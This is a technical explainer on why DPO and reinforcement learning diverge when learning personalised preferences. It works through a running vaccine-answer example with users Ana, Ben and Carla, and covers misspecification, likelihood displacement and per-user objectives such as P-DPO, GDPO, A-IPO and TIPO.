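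DPL is much less useful for personalisation. It can detect that people disagree about the detailed answer, but not that Ana wants it. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range would steer the model away from such answers altogether. DPL's estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution because, as Shirali and colleagues show, anonymous labels alone do not reliably determine how much users differ.

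### Whether reinforcement learning escapes the problem

Reinforcement learning on a pooled reward model has the same flaw. The reward model learns the 0.14 advantage for the short answer, and a policy that reaches the optimum writes the detailed answer 16% of the time, as it does under DPO. Sampling fresh answers doesn't help, because the same reward model scores them. Labelling each pair by majority vote, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common, makes the problem worse, because with a large enough panel a 53.6% majority produces the same label every time.

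Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value a method loses by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value the method achieves. In the example without a KL penalty, both methods produce a model that always gives the short answer, for an average value of 1.2 where 1.6 was possible, a ratio of 1.33. Gölz and colleagues treat RLHF and DPO as equivalent and prove that their worst-case ratio is much higher. An objective based on voting theory has a better guarantee, but every method has a ratio of at least 2.07 for some population when each user supplies one comparison and values range from 0 to 4.

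The two methods can still differ in practice. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's dialogues with three simulated user types who preferred different lengths, then trained Llama-3-8B on the anonymous labels. A reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, while DPO's implicit reward did so for only 67.4%. Training on unanimous labels raised each score by about 4 points. Hidden context can't explain the 22-point gap, because both models learned from the same labels. The study did not train a policy on the reward model, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce a better policy.

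Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if its reward comes from a source other than preference comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained by least squares on numerical ratings learns the mean value across contexts, although ratings require people to use the scale in similar ways. A system can also learn about the user during the conversation, as in Zhao and colleagues' simulated conversations, so that the context is no longer hidden.

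### One answer for everyone, or one for each person

Personalising the answer is a different goal from correcting the average, and it matters far more in the example. The table uses the same $\beta$ and reference model as before. The fourth row assumes that the system knows the size and tastes of both groups and has seen each user choose once between a short and a detailed answer.

| Policy | Detailed answer for Ben's group (%) | Detailed answer for Ana's group (%) | Mean value to users |
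|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20 | 20 | 1.28 |
| Trained on pooled comparisons | 16 | 16 | 1.26 |
| Trained on the true average reward | 36 | 36 | 1.34 |
| One past choice known for each user | 12 | 97 | 2.61 |
| Each user's group known | under 1 | over 99 | 2.79 |

Training on pooled comparisons leaves users slightly worse off on average than no training. Even a perfect correction gains only 0.08, because any single policy will disappoint one of the groups. Knowing just one of a user's past choices provides most of the available benefit. For example, if a user once picked a detailed answer, the chance that they belong to Ana's group rises from 40% to 85%.

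*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the losses accumulate, so a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

However, a single policy is sometimes the right goal. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and cases where the system cannot tell users apart. Both can apply to the vaccine question. Ana and Ben should get the same facts, and a system that has no information about either of them can only guess how much detail to include.

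## Why the two methods can part on the same preferences

Suppose DPO and reinforcement learning start from the same preference pairs, with Ana's and Ben's profiles in the prompts. In theory, both methods should produce the same policy. Researchers have proposed several reasons why they don't, but most of the supporting experiments used general preference data with no user information in the prompts. Applying these explanations to Ana and Ben is therefore an inference, except where the evidence comes from a study with several kinds of user or context.

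### A model too limited for the best policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any answer in any context. A real network can't, because all its answers depend on the same weights, so changing the probability of one changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO does in this situation, which statisticians call misspecification.

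Every setting of the weights corresponds to one set of implicit rewards. Together these sets form a surface $\mathcal R$ within the space of all possible reward functions, and the true reward $r^*$ usually lies off the surface. With unlimited data, DPO finds

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma(r^*_i-r^*_j)\,\Big\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\Big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the gap between the true and the predicted chance that $i$ wins. If the surface contains the true reward, DPO finds it whatever the counts are. Otherwise DPO settles for the closest point, and the counts determine which point is closest.

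Their example has three answers, worth 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$. The policy gives the answers the weights $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can favour the first only by disfavouring the second. Comparisons between the first and third answers call for a positive $\theta$, because the first is better. Comparisons that involve the second answer call for a negative one. With $\beta=1$ and equal probabilities at the start, the results are:

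| Training | First answer, worth 2 (%) | Second answer, worth 3 (%) | Third answer, worth 1 (%) | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 33 | 33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 21 | 48 | 31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, first against third ten times as often as the other pairs | 47 | 21 | 32 | 1.90 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 9 | 66 | 25 | 2.42 |

With the unequal counts, DPO favours the second-best answer and leaves users worse off than no training would, even though the labels are accurate and unlimited. A reward model that can score each answer freely recovers the true rewards from either set of counts, and reinforcement learning then finds the best available $\theta$.

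Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO. It gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number $\delta$ and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss. A penalty on the squared length of the average of $\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ keeps these numbers from representing reward differences that the policy could represent itself. In the example, the true rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The extra numbers can absorb 1.5, 1.5 and 0, a pattern the policy can't express. The remaining −0.5, 0.5 and 0 push the policy towards the second answer whatever the counts are. AuxDPO closely matches reinforcement learning only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near its starting point.

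Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro exam questions from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead raised accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These are large gains, but the comparison included only DPO-style methods, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO matches reinforcement learning. AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help by absorbing noisy labels.

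A reward model can be too limited as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the best policies that the two methods can reach with unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't represent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | The methods tie | DPO is at least as good |
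| **Policy can't represent it** | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win |

They argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to fall short. The reward model only has to score a finished answer, but the policy, a language model, has to choose its first word with a probability that reflects the reward of every possible continuation, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write it. This calculation can be complex even when the reward is simple.

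The same difference can affect how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, an estimator that searches for a small set of relevant features has an error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the errors differ roughly threefold, ignoring constants. However, an exact search for the best small set is usually impractical. Their error bound for a practical estimator is too loose to show a difference in the range where DPO's lower bound applies, and ordinary reward models use neither estimator.

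Shi and colleagues got results consistent with the theory in small experiments with GPT-2 Large on safety data. Reinforcement learning did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward. DPO did better when they left the policy unfrozen and restricted the reward model. They also trained both kinds of reward on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, and the separate reward model did increasingly better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

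Personalisation makes a limited policy more likely, since the same weights have to fit many people's tastes. If the policy in the earlier example of Ana's and Ben's groups is too small to use their profiles, but the reward model can use them, DPO can fit only the pooled choices, so it again writes the detailed answer 16% of the time. Reinforcement learning averages the two groups' rewards and writes it 36% of the time. Fresh pairs would not help DPO, because users' choices would split in the same way. This follows from the theory, but none of these experiments tested it with real or simulated users.

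### When the reference model rarely writes the preferred answer

A third user, Carla, teaches young children and wants the vaccine answer as a story. She values the story at 1 and the short answer at 0, but the reference model writes the story 2% of the time and the short answer otherwise. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy still writes the story only 13% of the time.

The DPO loss gives little sign of this. The table shows the loss on a pair in which Carla chose the story:

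| Probability of the story (%) | Gap in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 30 | 1.52 | 0.197 |
| 50 | 1.95 | 0.134 |

The loss falls by 81% before the model becomes as likely to write the story as the short answer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the general threshold. The preferred answer becomes at least as probable as the rejected one only when the loss on the pair is no higher than

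$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

where $c$ is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model is to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. For Carla, that number is 49, so $c$ is 3.9 and the threshold is 0.134. For Ana, whose preferred answer starts at 20%, $c$ is 1.4 and the threshold is 0.405. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest. Further training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting.

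Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives in cases like Carla's. By their theorem, the two are equivalent only if every pair satisfies

$$c < \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Carla's pair fails, because 3.9 is greater than 2. In their account, reinforcement learning then stops at 13%, while DPO keeps training the model to make the story more likely, without limit.

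The proof that the condition is necessary, however, includes each pair in only one order, as if Carla always chose the story. Bradley-Terry implies that she chooses it 73% of the time. If the data also include her opposing choices, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly 13%, the same probability that reinforcement learning reaches. Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive the same optimum for both methods without any condition on the reference model. With a single label, as in Ana's case, DPO keeps pushing towards the chosen answer, regardless of which answer is more likely under the reference model. One-sided labels can therefore lead DPO away from the optimum for the true reward, but a reference model that gives the preferred answer a low probability doesn't do so by itself.

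Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the optimal policy under reinforcement learning also prefers the rejected answer in these cases. They consider reinforcement learning more transparent, because developers can trace the problem to the penalty or the reward model, but the result for Carla is the same.

They report that 45.5% of pairs fail the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$. They calculate this figure from the probability of each exact text, and longer texts are generally less probable. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averaged 0.2. Much of the 45.5% may therefore reflect which answer was longer. A model that seldom writes one exact detailed answer may also still write detailed answers often.

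In another experiment, they made the reference model worse by training it to imitate the rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then achieved length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, constrained preference optimisation, achieved 24% to 28%. Their method, which differs from contrastive preference optimisation despite sharing the initials CPO, requires a larger gap between the two answers when the reference model gives them low probabilities. The experiment shows that training with a different loss can recover more performance from a poor reference model, but it didn't include reinforcement learning.

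Tests of existing models suggest that reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested two models trained with DPO and two trained with RLHF on pairs from AlpacaFarm. All four gave the preferred answer the higher probability only 40% to 42% of the time, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length.

Users with unusual tastes are the most likely to be in Carla's position under either method. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 would raise the probability of her story to 53%, but it would also loosen the penalty for every other user. Neither study tested this with profiles in the prompt.

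### When training makes the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model writes the detailed answer for Ana 20% of the time, the short one 30% and other answers 50%. After some training, the figures are 15%, 5% and 80%. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.39, but Ana gets the detailed answer less often.

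Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of the detailed answer, but the probability can also move to quite different answers. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Using IPO instead of DPO gave similar results.

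The explanation lies in how a model scores the next word. It computes an internal state, a list of numbers, and compares it with a vector for each word. DPO shifts the state in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$. Imagine vectors with only two coordinates, one for agreement and one for how natural the word is as a short reply:

| Word | Agreement | Short reply | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
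| No | −1.0 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Never | −1.2 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Yes | 1.0 | 1 | +1.2 |

The difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" is (0.2, 1). Their shared negative meaning almost cancels out, so the shift favours short replies in general and helps "Yes" more than "No". In a real model, training also changes the word vectors, but similarity between the two answers has the same kind of effect.

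For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states while it reads the preferred and the rejected answer, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\lVert h^+\rVert^2$$

They sorted the pairs in two general datasets into groups by this score and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop in probability.

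The most serious example concerns safety. In one experiment, models answered each harmful request twice and were then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals. Training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on those requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the only goal was to make it refuse. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

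Personalisation may make displacement more likely because a pair that isolates a taste, such as two accurate answers that differ only in depth, may contain answers that the model represents similarly. Displacement also gets worse when the preferred answer for one prompt is the rejected answer for another, as Razin and colleagues show, and Ana and Ben's flipped pairs have this pattern. If the model represents their prompts similarly, Ben's labels will lower the probability of the detailed answer for Ana too. Flipped pairs force a model to use the profile, but they may also push probability away from both answers.

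Some earlier results fit this account. Balepur and colleagues found that training on both orders improved personalisation but reduced quality, and in the *POPI* experiments a DPO model became better at ranking answers for users but worse at writing them. Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would other problems, such as faults in the rejected answers. *MDPO* guards against displacement by adding a term that keeps the preferred answer's implicit reward positive, though its context is images rather than users.

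Reinforcement learning can correct displacement, because the policy will eventually write the bad answer and a good reward model will penalise it.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

A DPO model's implicit reward can also be less reliable than a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using the same data, loss and starting model. The separate reward model computes the reward from its internal summary of the whole answer, while the implicit reward is DPO's log-ratio, which depends on the probability of every token.

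In one experiment, researchers trained six models on UltraFeedback. The separate reward model was usually more accurate than the implicit reward when they paraphrased or translated the test answers, and it also tended to do better on the original answers. The implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were further from the training data in subject.

Their explanation is that the implicit reward relies more on particular words. Raising the probability of one text does not necessarily raise the probability of a paraphrase, and may lower it. If a reward model represents the two texts similarly, raising the score of one will also raise the score of the other.

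They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Their test task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, yet the language model behind it couldn't write a single correct route. This is possible because, by a theorem, the total probability of good answers needs to grow by a factor of at most $e^{m/\beta}$ for the implicit reward to separate good answers from bad ones by a margin $m$, so a probability that starts close to zero can stay close to zero.

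For Ana, the finding on paraphrases matters most. Her choice of a detailed vaccine answer should also teach the model to give her a detailed answer about antibiotics, even though the wording will differ. A separate reward model may therefore apply her preference for detail to new questions more reliably than DPO. The mathematics and code results make this less certain, because a new question can change the subject as well as the wording.

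Shirali and colleagues simulated several kinds of user and found a 22-point gap between a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward. Razin and colleagues offer a possible reason for this gap, although neither model in the simulation was given the user's type. The *FSPO* results on real users' choices show that an implicit reward can learn personal tastes, but the study included no separate reward model for comparison.

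### Fixed answers and fresh ones

DPO's fixed set of answers becomes less informative as the policy moves away from the model that wrote them. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that early in DPO training, the model became better at ranking the pairs and its own answers won more comparisons. Later, its rankings kept improving but its answers won fewer comparisons. A developer who monitored only held-out pairs would have missed this decline, because the loss on those pairs was still decreasing.

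Online DPO tries to avoid this by collecting preferences on answers from the current policy. Shi and colleagues show that its loss approximates the reinforcement learning objective when the answers are chosen in a suitable way. Their method sometimes samples both answers from the current policy, and sometimes samples one from a version pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back towards it.

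The approximation is good when rewards are small or the policy already predicts them well. In the experiments, reinforcement learning's advantage over online DPO grew as the reward scale increased from 0.4 to 4. Users with strong preferences might therefore lose more from the approximation, though the experiments did not test this.

Whether fresh answers help also depends on which part of the system is limited. Online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning when the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can still do worse than reinforcement learning when only the policy is limited.

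General comparisons of DPO and PPO have usually mixed several of these causes. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues found PPO ahead of DPO by 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding. Shi and colleagues cite this comparison and attribute such results to a good reward model. They attribute DPO's win in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment to a weak reward model, but that can't fully explain the result, because DPO also won when PPO used the true reward.

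Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of fresh answers on personalised data and found no clear benefit, but their original candidates already came from the model's own SFT version.

Fresh answers can even make DPO worse. The refusal pairs in *Unintentional Unalignment* came from the model being trained, and they did harm because its two answers were so often similar. Refusals and harmful answers collected from various other models did not cause such a drop. The same could happen with Ana if a model that already knows her profile writes two detailed answers and asks her to choose between them.

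## Preference objectives built for many users

Common DPO variants such as IPO and SimPO change the formula without distinguishing between users. Of the several newer objectives that do, some add learned tokens, a stated belief or an inferred intent to the DPO loss, and one gives more weight to the steps on which users differ. Nash learning instead aims for a single policy that a divided population can accept. Most of these methods use information that the plain DPO baseline lacked, so a higher score does not by itself show that the loss is better.

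### A learned representation of each user

Ana may never describe her tastes, but her choices reveal them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduce personalised DPO (P-DPO), the method that later earned the highest ratings in *PRISM-X*. In the simplest version, the learned tokens before user $u$'s prompts are $e_0+o_u$, where everyone shares $e_0$ and only $o_u$ belongs to the user. In another version, each user's tokens are a weighted mixture of a few shared sets. The loss on one pair is

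$$-\alpha\log\sigma\big(m(u)\big)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(m(0)\big)$$

$$m(u)=\hat r(y_w,u)-\hat r(y_l,u),\qquad \hat r(y,u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $u=0$ stands for an unknown user, for whom the model has only the shared tokens $e_0$. The second term trains these tokens on all users' choices, which gives new users a reasonable default.

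In the first test, Li and colleagues relabelled summaries so that seven annotators always preferred the longer one and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues consider the empty summaries optimal, since the shortest possible summary earns the most reward for these annotators. No real reader wants an empty summary, so the result also shows how far one-sided labels can push a DPO model.

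A second test used the six opposing preference profiles from P-SOUPS as users. P-DPO was given only the user's identity, yet it beat the starting model 70% of the time even when that model's prompt included the user's true preference. It beat plain DPO 91% of the time, but plain DPO was given no information about the user.

The fairest comparison used PRISM, where both methods had the user's written profile. P-DPO won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, depending on the version. However, Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score 65% if 30% of the comparisons were ties. P-DPO also had no personal tokens for half of the 20 test users, because they were new to the model. Its lead over DPO trained on pooled ratings was also small in *PRISM-X*.

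### Whether the reference model sees the user

In P-DPO's loss, the policy sees the user but the reference model does not. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) make the same choice in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, where the policy reads a user's past choices $H$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w,H)-\hat r(y_l,H)\big),\qquad \hat r(y,H)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

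The derivation of DPO works either way, but the implicit reward changes. When only the policy sees the context $c$, the implicit reward has two parts:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first part is the change made by training, and the second is the effect the context already had on the untrained model. If the reference model also sees the context, only the first part remains.

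Suppose the untrained model writes the detailed vaccine answer 20% of the time without a profile and 50% of the time with Ana's. As before, $\beta$ is 0.5 and her preferred answer is worth 1 more than the other. Suppose also that when the prompt adds that she is on the bus, she wants the short answer, but the model still writes the detailed one 50% of the time.

| | Reference model without the context | Reference model with the context |
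|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer's lead in implicit reward before training | 0.69 | 0 |
| Loss before training, if she chose the detailed answer | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Optimal share of detailed answers when she wants detail (%) | 65 | 88 |
| Optimal share of detailed answers on the bus (%) | 3 | 12 |

When the reference model sees the profile, training can build on how the model already uses it. This helps when the model uses the profile well, and hurts when it applies a preference where it shouldn't, as the models in *PairPref* often did. It also affects how to interpret measurements, because an implicit reward that barely changes with the profile may then mean only that the model uses the profile about as much as it did before training.

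Lau and colleagues trained a small transformer on a toy problem with four possible answers and three groups of users. Its rewards rose over 15 turns as it received more of a user's choices, and it beat a method that trains one model per group and blends them. But the experiment can't show whether the reference policy should be given the user's history, because their reference policy picked among the four answers at random and the history would not have changed it.

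### Reproducing a group's range of beliefs

Sometimes nobody knows what a particular user believes, but a survey shows how common each belief is. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) designed GDPO for this situation in *No Preference Left Behind*. They want repeated answers from the model to vary as much as the group's opinions do. The method has four steps:

1. Developers count how common each belief is among the group's answers to a question, which gives a target distribution $p^*(b\mid x)$.
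2. The model learns to state a belief before answering, with probabilities that match the target.
3. With the belief now in the prompt, the model learns by DPO to prefer an answer that expresses it to one that expresses another belief.
4. In use, the model draws a belief and then writes an answer to match.

The loss adds the second and third steps together:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(b\mid x),\,p^*(b\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,b)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,b)}\right)$$

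Yao and colleagues built dialogues from opinion surveys in three countries. The table shows the average distance between Pythia-2.8B's beliefs and the country's, where 0 is a perfect match. It also shows how often the model's answer expressed the belief it had just stated.

| Training | Distance: US | Distance: Pakistan | Distance: South Africa | Answer matches belief: US (%) | Answer matches belief: Pakistan (%) | Answer matches belief: South Africa (%) |
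|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 46.9 | 38.7 | 46.9 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 58.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

DPO moved the beliefs much further from the target than SFT did. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that conflicting pairs cancel each other out and leave the majority's preference, but the optimal policy gives a more exact one. In their data, the accepted belief follows the group's distribution and the rejected one is random. Belief $i$ therefore beats belief $j$ in a share $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of their comparisons, which is what Bradley-Terry predicts if each belief's reward is $\ln p^*$. The best policy is then

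$$\pi^*(b\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)\;p^*(b\mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of people hold one belief and 40% another, and the reference model already reproduces these shares after SFT. A model at DPO's optimum states the majority belief 77% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and 99% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Reinforcement learning on the same labels has the same optimum, because both methods optimise for high reward rather than for matching a distribution. Better preference pairs of this kind would not help, so a different objective is justified if the goal is to represent a population.

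Yao and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this. The calibration term alone brought the model much closer to the target, but the DPO term alone did not.

Representing a population is a different goal from serving Ana. Suppose 60% of users share Ben's taste and 40% share Ana's. A model that draws a taste at random in those proportions suits the user 52% of the time, while one that always follows the majority does so 60% of the time. Random drawing is better for Ana's group, which gets what it wants 40% of the time instead of never. But if the model is given Ana's taste, it doesn't need to draw one, and GDPO reduces to ordinary DPO with the context in both prompts.

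GDPO also needs a separate model for each group and data in which the beliefs are explicit. In the Apple team's comparisons, it usually scored below GRPO.

### Inferring intent from the prompt

Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) aim to recover context that nobody stated. Their method, adaptive intent-driven preference optimisation (*A-IPO*), breaks the prompt into sub-questions, retrieves related text from Wikipedia and checks it for accuracy. A classifier then predicts the user's intent $I$. With $m(x,I)$ for the usual DPO margin, given the intent in both the policy's and the reference model's prompts, the loss is

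$$-\log\sigma\big(m(x,I)\big)-\lambda\big[\mathrm{sim}(y_w,I)-\mathrm{sim}(y_l,I)\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(I\mid x)\,\|\,p(I)\big)$$

The middle term compares how similar each answer is to the intent. The last term keeps the predicted intents $q$ close to a prior distribution $p$.

Part of their case against DPO concerns a prompt with two equally common hidden contexts. The log-ratio gap between the two answers is +2 in one context and −2 in the other, so the average gap is zero, which would give a loss of log 2, or 0.693. They point out that the average of the two losses is higher than this. With $\beta=0.5$, for example, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81.

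The calculation holds only while the model keeps that gap. A policy that can't see the context has a single gap between the two answers, which counts as +2 when the label agrees with it and −2 when it doesn't. Training can shrink the gap to zero, where the loss is log 2. For an even split, this is the lowest loss a context-blind model can reach. As the earlier entropy calculation shows, the minimum is lower for an uneven split, and close to zero if the context is in the prompt and users choose consistently.

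*A-IPO* also has this problem, because it infers the intent from the prompt. If Ana and Ben type the same question, it predicts the same intents for both. It can help only when the prompt contains a clue. In the paper's example, someone asks which drink probably caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and the name is meant to indicate the cultural context. Wang, Ali and colleagues acknowledge that inferences like this can amplify stereotypes, and in this example a wrong guess could also mislead someone about their health.

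The paper also proves that the similarity term increases the margin between the two answers, but the proof only shows that adding a positive number to the margin makes it larger. It does not show that the model writes better answers. In the loss as printed, the similarity term contains no policy probability, so it can train the part that infers intent but cannot directly train the policy.

The main test, REAL-PREF, has 231 kinds of intent related to culture, food, religion and similar subjects. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

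| Training | Win rate: GPT-2 Large | Win rate: Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6 | 31.9 |
| GDPO | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| A-IPO, same fixed intent for every prompt | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| A-IPO, no similarity term | 62.1 | 40.2 |
| A-IPO | 68.1 | 41.6 |

The version without the similarity term is closest to plain DPO with the intent in its prompt. It beats DPO by 3.5 points with GPT-2 and 8.3 with Pythia. But most of the Pythia gain appears even when every prompt has the same uninformative intent, so something other than knowing the intent must have caused that part. The standard error with 731 test prompts is about 1.8 points, so the differences between Pythia's three A-IPO versions may be noise. GPT-2's 6-point gain from the similarity term is less likely to be noise, but the proof doesn't explain it.

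Another of the paper's tests uses survey questions and marks the most popular opinion as the preferred answer. A model that always picks the majority opinion would therefore score well, which works against the test's aim.

### Weighting the steps where users differ

Two users may want a task done in nearly the same way, with a few important differences. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, where an agent operates phone apps for two personas. One puts privacy first and refuses optional permissions or logs out afterwards, while the other wants the quickest route. Most steps, such as tapping the search bar, are the same for both.

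Their method, TIPO, lines up the preferred and rejected sequences step by step and fills any gap with a "no action" placeholder. If $z_t$ is the DPO margin at step $t$, the loss for that step is

$$-\log\sigma\big(g_t\,\alpha_t\,z_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\Delta s_t}{\Delta_{\max}},0,1\Big)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\Delta s_t$ is the difference between the two actions' scores on a rule-based measure of how well each suits the persona. Refusing a permission rather than granting it gets a large weight, while an ordinary tap gets a weight of zero and so isn't trained on. The gate $g_t$ is 0 when the preferred sequence contains a placeholder and 1 otherwise.

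This is the best-controlled comparison of the four methods because every trained model started from the same SFT data and had the persona in its prompt. Compliance in the table measures how much of the persona's characteristic behaviour the agent reproduced. The last column gives the share of tasks where the agent behaved clearly differently for the two personas.

| Training | Step success (%) | Compliance | Personas distinguished (%) |
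|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.2 | 36.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 31.9 | 59.3 |
| IPO | 65.4 | 35.6 | 63.0 |
| SimPO | 64.1 | 35.9 | 63.0 |
| CPO | 65.0 | 34.3 | 48.1 |
| ORPO | 65.5 | 30.6 | 48.1 |
| TIPO | 65.6 | 46.2 | 66.7 |

None of the standard losses matched SFT on compliance, but TIPO beat SFT by 9 points. Weighting without the gate raised compliance from DPO's 31.9 to 38.9, and the gate without weighting raised it to 35.5. The evidence on distinguishing personas is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with a test of 27 tasks, in which case TIPO would have succeeded on 18 and DPO on 16.

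TIPO also used the step scores, which the other losses did not. Part of the problem it solves comes from the step-by-step format, since ordinary DPO can compare sequences of different lengths without placeholders. The gate can also remove a real preference. When the user who wants the quickest route would rather not log out, the preferred sequence has a placeholder at that step, and the gate discards the comparison.

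### One policy for people who disagree

If one policy has to serve everybody, its objective must settle their disagreements somehow. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit voting rules, which may commit developers to values they did not intend. DPO on pooled data uses the Borda count. Nash learning replaces it with a game between two policies, each trying to write the answer that people prefer:

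$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

The solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the motivation: pooled preferences can form cycles, which no Bradley-Terry reward can represent. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers as follows:

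| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | short | medium | detailed |
| Two | medium | detailed | short |
| Three | detailed | short | medium |

If two thirds of people prefer short answers to medium ones, two thirds prefer medium to detailed, and two thirds prefer detailed to short, Nash learning produces each kind of answer a third of the time.

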